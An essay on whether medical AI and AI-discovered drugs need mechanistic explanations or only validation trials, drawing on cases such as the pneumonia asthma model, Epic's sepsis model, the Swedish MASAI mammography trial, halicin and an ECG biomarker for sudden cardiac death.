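Philosophers disagree about whether a trial alone can establish that a treatment works. In "Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences" (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim in medicine normally needs evidence both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. A credible mechanism makes it less likely that the correlation comes from a hidden common cause. Scientists still have to compare outcomes, because the mechanism may be too weak to matter, or other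 effects of the same drug may cancel it out.

Beta-carotene seemed to have both kinds of evidence. Defenders of the thesis can fairly answer that neither kind was strong enough, because people who eat a lot of vegetables also differ in other ways, and nobody had shown that the pills protected smokers' lungs. But it took a trial to convince people that the evidence had been too weak.

The thesis only requires scientists to establish that a mechanism exists, which they can do without knowing its details. Williamson and others who defend the thesis accept that several large, well-run trials can sometimes establish this by themselves. If the trials rule out chance, bias and other causes, the only explanation left is that the treatment does something in the body. On this reading, the migraine pill could satisfy the thesis even if nobody knew how it worked.

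Since the 1990s, the evidence-based medicine movement has urged doctors to rely on trials more than on theory or experience. Its rankings of evidence usually put reasoning from mechanisms at or near the bottom. Supporters such as Jeremy Howick reply to Russo and Williamson that a good comparison is enough if the effect is too large for bias or chance to explain, and that demanding a mechanism as well can lead to avoidable deaths. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell from 18% of patients in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because germ theory didn't exist yet and his own explanation didn't persuade them.

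The other side can point to a randomised trial of prayer that the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici published in 2001, with 3,393 patients who had had blood infections. Someone prayed for half of them, four to ten years after they had been in hospital. The patients in that half had had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concludes that prayer changes the past. People dismiss the result because they know something about how the world works, and that knowledge must also be relevant in less absurd cases.

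### How much one trial proves

Probability theory can put a figure on how much it should count. As before, suppose a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. A working drug is then 0.9/0.025 = 36 times as likely to pass as a useless one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds that the drug works after a pass = 36 × odds before the trial

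If a tenth of candidates work, for example, the odds that a given candidate works are 1 to 9 before the trial and 4 to 1, or 80%, after a pass. A second, independent success multiplies the odds by 36 again.

| Share of candidates that work | Chance that the drug works after one positive trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 56% |

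A mechanism can matter in the first column, because a well-tested one suggests that a drug belongs to a group in which many candidates work. Suppose genetic support raises the share that work from 10% to 26%, in line with the ratio that Minikel and colleagues found. The odds before the trial roughly triple, and the chance that a drug works after one positive trial rises from 80% to 93%. Without genetic support, a second positive trial would raise that chance from 80% to 99%. On these figures, good evidence about the target is useful, but a second trial is much more useful.

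A company can use genetic evidence to drop weak drug candidates before paying for trials in patients. If two candidates have equally good results from large trials, knowing the mechanism behind each hardly changes the odds that it works, though it may still help doctors predict side effects.

The calculation assumes that a useless drug can pass only by luck. But two trials that measure the same misleading surrogate can both be wrong for the same reason, and then the second adds very little evidence. The calculation also assumes that people estimate the starting odds realistically. Before the arrhythmia trial, cardiologists would have put the odds for their drugs very high, because they trusted a theory that nobody had properly tested.

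### What happens if AI floods the trials

Suppose companies test 1,000 candidates a year, of which 100 work. About 90 good drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones pass the tests. AI supplies another 9,000 candidates, of which only 90 work, and nobody can tell the new candidates from the original 1,000.

If companies could test all 10,000 candidates, about 171 good drugs and 245 useless ones would pass. Patients would have nearly twice as many good drugs as before, but most of the new drugs on the market wouldn't work. If companies could still run only 1,000 trials and picked candidates at random, about 17 good drugs and 25 useless ones would pass, and patients would be much worse off than before AI.

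Real companies don't pick at random, and a company that could recognise the original 1,000 would test those first. More candidates do harm only if they make the good ones harder to find. The Phase 2 results of AI-designed drugs show no sign of this yet, though they cover only a few projects.

Regulators could also require a second trial for any candidate supported only by a model's prediction. Of the 9,000 AI candidates, about 304 would pass a first trial and need a second. Around 73 good drugs and five or six useless ones would pass both. The second trials would add little to the cost of the 9,000 first trials.

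Weeding out most of the candidates before trials would be far better, and it doesn't require a mechanism. Suppose a model flags 80% of the candidates that work and 5% of those that don't, and nobody can follow its reasoning. A flag multiplies the odds that a candidate works by 0.8/0.05 = 16, so a candidate that began with a 1% chance now has a 14% chance, and one positive trial raises this to 85%. Of the 9,000 candidates, the model would flag about 72 that work and 446 that don't. Companies would need to run only 518 first trials, but would lose the 18 good drugs that the model didn't flag.

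In this example, an opaque model improves a drug's chances more than genetic support did, so critics can't say that only an explanation can do that. The nearest-gene rule is a modest real case. It doesn't explain how a variant affects a gene, but it predicts approvals as well as methods that use far more biology.

It is hard to tell whether a model is that good. Its developers must measure the 80% and the 5% on drugs whose trial results it couldn't have learned in training, and a model trained on the medical literature may already have learned how most past trials ended. The score that Ji and colleagues tested had a similar advantage, because its makers trained it partly on genes that existing drugs had shown to matter, and it still did no better than picking the nearest gene. For a fair test, developers must record predictions before the trials finish and compare them with hundreds of results,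 which will take years to collect. Even then, a model with a good record on familiar proteins may do badly on a new kind of target. Researchers who know the mechanism have some idea of whether the new target resembles the old ones, but users of an opaque model may find out only when the trials begin to fail.

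## Is an opaque medical program like an opaque drug?

Lithium, metformin and the optimists' other precedents are all drugs. Supporters of the Validation View apply the same standard to software. In their view, a program that reads scans or predicts who will fall ill needs good test results but no explanation. The comparison holds only if a program that works in one hospital also works in others, as a drug usually does.

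### What can change after the test

Every hospital can run an identical copy of a program, so a program can be as uniform as a pill. But a pill acts on human bodies, which work in much the same way everywhere, while a program acts on data, which vary with the camera, the staff who use it and the way local doctors keep records. Grote notes that distribution shift, a difference between the cases a program was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on, can spoil a program's performance even in another hospital in the same city. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting.

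The simplest shift is a change in how common the disease is. Suppose a program catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic, 100 of whom have cancer, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are right. Among 10,000 people at a screening centre, 50 of whom have cancer, it raises 45 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so only 8% are right. Blood tests have the same problem, and statisticians can correct for it without knowing how the program works. Changes in the images or records are harder to correct for, because nobody knows which of their features the program relies on.

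Makers also update their programs. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a program that reads mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of the cancers that came to light between screenings. A trial of the old version is therefore only indirect evidence about the new one. A chemist who altered the migraine pill's molecule would have a new drug that needed new trials, whereas the FDA lets makers of medical AI clear some updates with it in advance.

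An advisory program also works only through the people who read its advice, and it may change how they work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Polish study of 19 doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted an AI that points out growths, and in 22.4% when they worked without the AI after its adoption. The study compared only three months before with three months after, and something else may have changed. If the AI caused the decline, it has a side effect on doctors that no test of its accuracy would reveal.

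### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for explanations comes from an American project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

They measured each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients because of something they had noticed in another model.

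That model consisted of rules people could read, and one rule said that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept these patients alive.

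The researchers inferred that the neural network had picked up the asthma pattern because it had learned from the same data. They couldn't see what it had learned, though people often tell the story as if someone had caught it making the mistake. They knew ways to correct it for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get extra care and so look safer than they were.

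Alex John London, whose defence of opaque programs relies on testing, replies that the prediction was correct, because asthma patients who received the usual care were less likely to die. It would have been a mistake to use the prediction to decide who could go without that care, because it didn't predict what would happen to patients who went without. With detailed treatment records, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous for patients who don't get intensive care.

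Caruana (2022) agrees with part of this in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The slides describe the original model as correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The two sides still disagree about how anyone would notice the problem in a model they couldn't read. Data from more patients at the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because asthma patients there also survived more often.

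Even a randomised trial might not reveal that a program harms some patients. Suppose a program decides whom to admit among 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have asthma. Among the 9,500 without asthma, better decisions cut the death rate from 11% to 9%, which prevents 190 deaths. Among those with asthma, the death rate rises from 5% to 15%, which causes 50 more deaths. The trial would show 140 fewer deaths overall, and nobody would find the harm unless they looked at the asthma patients separately.

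Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was both accurate and readable. Theirs has the form

*g*(risk) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of factors. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and *g* converts the risk to a scale on which the effects can be added. A doctor can look at the term for asthma, see that it lowers the risk, and set the term to zero. On records of 14,199 patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the two opaque methods in the same comparison.

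The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. So the fear of further hidden patterns was reasonable. But a readable model helps only if someone recognises the mistake. Doctors know that asthma is bad for the lungs, but they might find a misleading curve for an unfamiliar blood marker plausible.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

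Programs that read images can also be right for the wrong reasons. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. The network could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that staff place beside the patient. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from these two hospitals but only 0.82 on X-rays from elsewhere.

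Computer scientists call this shortcut learning, because the model has learned a pattern that predicts the right answer in its training data but is unrelated to the disease. The COVID-19 pandemic produced many more examples. Developers in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such models in 2021 and, as Grote reports, found that many relied on text in the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders.

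Optimists can rightly point out that a test in a new hospital is enough to expose a shortcut, with no need to look inside the model. But the test shows only that the model fails. DeGrave's team used explanation methods to find out why, which developers need to know to fix the model.

Larger and more varied training sets have since made image models more robust, but Grote notes that privacy rules make such sets hard to build in medicine. Developers can also remove a shortcut once they know about it. In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tried this with models that used signs of a patient's race, sex or age as shortcuts. The corrections worked at the hospital that supplied the training data but often failed at others.

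### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection, and patients can die within hours. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record and alerted staff when the risk was high. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone had tested it independently, according to Sánchez.

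Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors were unlikely to notice this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, helps explain why the model could look better than it was. Its AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than guessing. Much of the time, it was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic overhauled the model in 2022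 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

Yet the original model did some good when Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested it on about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland. Doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings for a randomly assigned group of patients, while the rest received usual care without them. The first group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the second. A mediocre predictor can evidently help if the hospital arranges for someone to act on its warnings quickly.

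Epic's model is a poor argument against the Validation View, because hospitals following that view would not have used the model until someone had tested it properly. Its use shows that hospitals may adopt software on weaker evidence than they would accept for a drug.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for the Validation View comes from MASAI, a trial in southern Sweden that tested whether AI could help radiologists screen for breast cancer. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

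In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For the riskier mammograms, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were instructed to look at the whole image before turning the marks on. The radiologists made every decision about whom to call back for more tests.

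Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then reported on interval cancers, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The table combines the two reports with a count of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
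|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI would increase the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, but allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore met the target but hasn't been shown to reduce interval cancers.

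The benefit of the extra detections to patients is less clear. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have been found later or never. Finding a cancer earlier could save the patient's life, but treating one that would never have been found only does harm.

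The types of cancer found don't settle the matter. AI did not find more of the low-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

The trial succeeded without anyone having to explain Transpara's scores, and the program's maker keeps its code secret. The marks showed radiologists where to look, but not what the program had found there. However, radiologists still decided whom to call back, and they called back only 39% of the women whose mammograms the program put in its highest risk category. Laboratory tests on tissue determined who had cancer. The trial therefore supports letting radiologists use this program, but doesn't show what would happen if the program read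 mammograms alone.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes further limits of the trial, which took place in one country with one AI program, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Results from routine use elsewhere are encouraging. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Danish screening found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, up from 7.0, while false alarms fell. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, but agreement across three countries suggests that AI for mammography transfers to new settings better than one would expect from Grote's argument. This may be partly because screening programmes take much the same images everywhere.

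### High scores on simulated cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO handles a much wider task than finding tumours in one kind of image. In a study in *Science* in October 2026, the system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

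These very large differences leave little doubt that the system is better than most doctors at this kind of test. But a simulated patient can't leave out an embarrassing symptom, refuse a scan or get worse while waiting for a result. In a version of the test that Microsoft described in 2025, a language model with the case record answered the questions and made up plausible results for tests the real doctors hadn't ordered. Since nobody received treatment, the study can't show whether patients would live longer. It is more like an excellent laboratory result for a new drug than a successful Phase 3 trial.

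An accurate program may also do little to help the doctor who consults it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, an AI model now several generations old, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, but a likely reason is that they couldn't tell when to prefer its answer to their own. Radiologists in the Swedish trial could look at the spot the program had marked, but checking a diagnosis in a written case can take as much thought as making one.

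### Readable models and added explanations

Developers can give doctors reasons for a program's output in two ways. They can build a model that people can read, as Caruana and colleagues did, or keep an opaque model and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation.

Cynthia Rudin argues in "Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions" (2019) that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which cases those are. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, can be even less informative. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat map for labelling a photograph "husky" looks almost the same as the one for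 labelling the same photograph "flute".

Rudin expects readable models to match opaque ones, partly because people who can see how a model works often find errors in the data and can then train a better one. The pneumonia results support this expectation for data in a table of ages, symptoms and test results. Images are harder because a single pixel in a scan means nothing by itself. Grote describes one compromise, a neural network by Alina Barnett and colleagues that assesses mammograms by comparing them with earlier cases, much as radiologists do. It is easier to follow than an ordinary network, though its parts are still complex.

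Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam share Rudin's distrust of added explanations but draw a different conclusion. In "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care" (2021), they consider a heat map that highlights part of a chest X-ray. The program may have used signs of pneumonia there, the outline of the heart or some quirk of the X-ray machine, and the map looks the same in each case. Doctors will tend to assume that the program used whatever they would have used themselves. They accept that developers can use such methods to look for faults, but they think doctors should rely on thorough testing across many groups of patients.

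Holm answers that an explanation can be useful without being exact. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a heated gas pushes harder on its container. The comparison is fair, but physicists know when the gas law is accurate and when it isn't. Heat maps have a much worse record. Grote describes an experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network with one whose settings were random. Some popular methods produced much the same heat maps for both, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Holm accepts that explanation methods have yet to earn the kind of trust that tested scientific models have.

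### What patients and doctors need to know

An example from Bjerring and Busch illustrates Holm's argument that doctors need reasons to offer their patients. An opaque program ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts removal of both breasts first, and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the program is usually right but not why it ranks this operation above a smaller one.

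She does need to hear more than that, but her doctor may be able to tell her without knowing how the program works. She wants to know how likely her cancer is to return after each operation. A program that gave her those chances, with good evidence that they were accurate, would help her choose even if nobody could follow its calculations. A readable program that only ranked the operations would help her less. Grote also doubts that explaining individual outputs is the best way to inform patients, and thinks doctors should tell them how the program works in general.

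Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, focus more on what doctors do. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, and they reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be one too. Doctors sometimes reject advice from a program with a good record, and they do this more often if they can't see how the program works. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time by themselves. If an opaque program is right 95% of the time but doctors follow it in only half of their cases, chosen more or less at random, they end up right 87.5% of the time. If a readable program is right 90% of the time and doctors follow it in 90% of cases, they end up right 89% of the time.

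The example depends entirely on how doctors behave. If they ignored the opaque program mainly when it was wrong, it would easily do better than the other program. London could reasonably answer that a trial comparing patients' outcomes under the two programs would settle the question, since the trial would measure each program and its users together. But Hatherley and colleagues are right that a program's accuracy alone can't settle it. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

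### Whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes

If explanations make doctors safer, doctors who see them should be better at rejecting bad advice. They need help with this. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Among the inexperienced, the share fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real program's would be, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in practice. Training may not prevent the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them faulty advice.

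In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining a model's advice helps clinicians. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe and asked for the cause. Advice from a good model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map highlighting parts of the X-ray. The researchers also deliberately biased some models, including one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one. The difference between those two drops could easily have been luck, even though the heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

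In a 2024 experiment with 220 physicians, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's chest X-ray diagnoses. One highlighted the relevant area of the X-ray, and the other showed similar X-rays from past cases. When the AI was right, 92.8% of physicians' diagnoses were correct with highlighting, compared with 85.3% with past cases. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. If the AI were right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would be 5.5 points higher with highlighting than with past cases, even though highlighting made physicians slightly worse at spotting the AI's errors. Hatherley and colleagues could count this as a benefit of explanations, but critics of black boxes usually want explanations to help physicians catch errors.

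Written reasoning may work better. In "The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology" (2025), Philipp Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists a language model's diagnosis either alone or with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by a further 7 percentage points. The researchers think it helped radiologists notice and correct the model's mistakes. That is plausible, because written reasoning contains claims that a radiologist can check against the image, and a coloured patch doesn't. But accuracy would also rise if the reasoning merely made radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

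So far, explanations have been more useful to developers than to doctors. The researchers who noticed the asthma rule and the COVID-19 shortcuts could study a model's behaviour across thousands of patients, and they had time to investigate anything odd. A doctor with one patient and one heat map has a much harder job. The doctors using Epic's model could not have learned from an explanation of a single alert that the model was missing two thirds of sepsis cases. Someone had to compare its predictions with what happened to the patients.

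## Can an explanation be recovered after the discovery?

If laboratories could explain a treatment cheaply and soon after it passed its trials, the two sides would have much less to argue about. Doctors could prescribe the migraine pill at once, and scientists would explain how it works a little later.

However, researchers may need to explain both how the treatment works in the body and what the AI relied on in choosing it, which could be no more than a quirk in its training data.

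### Two antibiotics

In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT described halicin, one of the first antibiotics found with AI. They tested about 2,300 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli*, then trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop the bacteria growing. They used the network to rank about 6,000 compounds already studied as possible drugs. Halicin, once a candidate for treating diabetes, ranked near the top, although its structure is unlike that of ordinary antibiotics. It killed many kinds of bacteria and cleared infections in mice.

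The network's ranking did not show how halicin kills bacteria. Microbiologists often learn how a drug works by growing bacteria with it until resistant ones appear, then looking for the mutated gene, which tends to encode the drug's target. That didn't work here, because no resistant *E. coli* appeared in 30 days. The team instead looked at which genes the bacteria switched on and off in response to the drug. The pattern suggested that halicin disrupts the flow of protons across the cell membrane, which bacteria use to make energy, and further experiments supported this. The team published the proposed mechanism in the same paper as the drug.

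AI helped explain enterololin rather than discover it. Stokes, by then at McMaster University in Canada, was looking for a drug against a type of *E. coli* that can worsen Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* reports that his team screened 10,747 molecules. This was a conventional laboratory screen, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*. Enterololin was already known to block an enzyme called Bub1, as *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* notes. In mice, it treated the infection while sparing most other gut bacteria.

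The AI was DiffDock, a program from MIT that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. It starts with the molecule in random positions and adjusts them step by step towards arrangements like those in known protein-drug pairs. In under two minutes, it predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that *E. coli* needs to survive. LolCDE helps move fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane.

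The researchers already suspected that the drug acts on LolCDE and used DiffDock to explore the idea, according to a passage of their scientific paper quoted by ContagionLive (2025). McMaster's announcement, *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025), overstates the AI's part by crediting it with predicting exactly how the drug works.

The researchers then tested the prediction in three ways, listed in Digital Watch's *MIT AI reveals how antibiotic targets Crohn’s bacteria*. They bred resistant bacteria and found that the mutations were mostly in genes for parts of LolCDE. They measured which genes the bacteria switched on in response to the drug. They also used gene editing to make bacteria produce less of the suspected target, which should change their sensitivity to the drug if the prediction is right.

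Stokes estimates that such a study can take up to two years and cost about $2 million, whereas this one took six months and cost $60,000. It's hard to say how much of the saving came from DiffDock, since the team started with a good guess. Still, $60,000 is only 1.5% of the cost of an average Phase 1 trial, by Santoro's figure, so at that price there would be little reason to leave a new drug unexplained.

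Nobody can follow how DiffDock arrived at LolCDE, but nobody has to, because the evidence comes from the mutated bacteria. An opaque model can therefore help produce an explanation that people understand, as long as they can test the explanation separately.

Antibiotics are unusually easy to explain. Bacteria divide in under an hour, so researchers can breed resistant ones within weeks to help work out how a drug acts, and a drug that kills bacteria in a dish already does most of what doctors want. A drug for depression or migraine has to change how a person feels, and researchers can't use breeding experiments to study how it does that in patients.

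### Ideas from a chess program

Interpretability is a separate field of research that tries to find out what a model relied on. One of its most impressive results involves AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero used concepts that grandmasters didn't know but could learn, and published their findings in 2025 in "Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero".

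When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns the board into a long list of numbers. The researchers took positions in which the program preferred one line of play to another and recorded these numbers along both lines. They then searched for a short list of weights, *v*, such that

*v* · *a* > *v* · *b*

for matching positions *a* on the preferred line and *b* on the rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the same weights separate good lines from bad ones in many positions, they may represent an idea the program uses, such as a kind of long-term plan.

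Most of these candidate ideas are useless to people, so the researchers filtered them. They showed examples of each idea to a weaker version of the network and kept the idea only if the weaker network then chose better moves in new positions. They also discarded ideas that already appeared in human games.

Finally, four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But it suggests that people can learn from a network even when nobody has put its ideas into words.

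The grandmasters didn't necessarily learn an explanation. A player may recognise when to give up a pawn for a long-term advantage without being able to say why it works. By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, such a finding isn't yet understood. Chess also has advantages that medicine lacks, because AlphaZero can produce as many examples as anyone wants and a computer can check every move.

### Models of proteins and DNA

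Biologists use a related method on models trained on protein or DNA sequences. A single number inside such a model may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of "features", only a few of which may be active at once. They then compare the sequences that activate each feature with what biologists already know. To check whether the model uses a feature, they strengthen or weaken it and see whether the output changes as expected.

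In 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou published work applying this method to ESM-2, a protein model. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules, compared with at most 46 when they looked at the network's own units. Some features also pointed to parts of proteins that were unlabelled in databases. In the same year, the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of life, found features marking where the coding parts of genes begin and end, although these were not labelled in the training data.

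AI can now do some of this research. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about how a model works, runs experiments and checks the results. In one case study, the agents found features in biological models and adjusted them to steer the output towards a desired property. If this becomes reliable, explaining a model could take much less effort.

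The weakness of this approach is that researchers recognise a feature by matching it to something they know. They can easily label a feature for a binding site, but one for a pattern that no biologist has noticed looks much like a meaningless feature, even though it might be the most valuable thing in the model. Researchers have sometimes found such features. In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They presented fragment length as a new kind of marker for the disease.

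### A warning sign in the heartbeat

*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to get from an opaque medical model to a biological explanation. An implanted defibrillator can stop the chaotic heart rhythms that cause sudden death, but doctors have to know who needs one. They decide mainly by using ultrasound to measure the fraction of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, but this misses most of the people who die suddenly.

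The researchers trained a network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The ECGs came from a whole region of Sweden and were linked to death certificates. The researchers set aside 40% of the patients and didn't look at their data until *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. In that group, the model rated 2.2% of ECGs as high-risk, and 7.0% of these were followed by sudden cardiac death within a year. Among patients with a poor ultrasound result, the rate was 4.6%. About 86% of the high-risk ECGs came from patients whom the ultrasound measure hadn't flagged. Only 143 people in the set-aside group died suddenly within a year of an ECG, so the true rate behind the 7.0% could be anywhere from 4.9% to 9.5%.

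The model also predicted dangerous heart rhythms in American patients without retraining, using ECGs from another manufacturer's system. This makes it unlikely that the model relied on a quirk of the Swedish equipment, the way the pneumonia network relied on metal markers.

Heat maps showed which part of the heartbeat affected the model's estimate of risk, but nobody could see what was unusual about that part. So the researchers trained a second network that could compress a heartbeat into 512 numbers and redraw it from them. They took a real heartbeat from a low-risk patient, changed the numbers slightly in the direction that raised the first model's estimate of risk, and redrew it. They repeated this up to 2,000 times. The result was like a short film of one patient's heartbeat becoming more dangerous, with most other differences between patients removed.

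When the researchers did this for 56 heartbeats, some of the changes were familiar signs of heart disease. One was new, as far as they know. In one of the ECG's twelve views of the heart, the sharp downward stroke at the end of the main spike became slurred. They turned this into a simple measurement, which predicted sudden death in Sweden and dangerous rhythms in the United States even after they allowed for standard ECG measurements. In Taiwan the effect was about as large, but there were too few patients to rule out chance. In their slides for *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, Obermeyer and Gossen call the difference "pretty obvious (ex post)".

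The slurring is probably only part of what the model uses, since it adds about as much information as one of the familiar signs. But doctors can look for it, argue about it and try to find its cause, which they couldn't do with a risk score.

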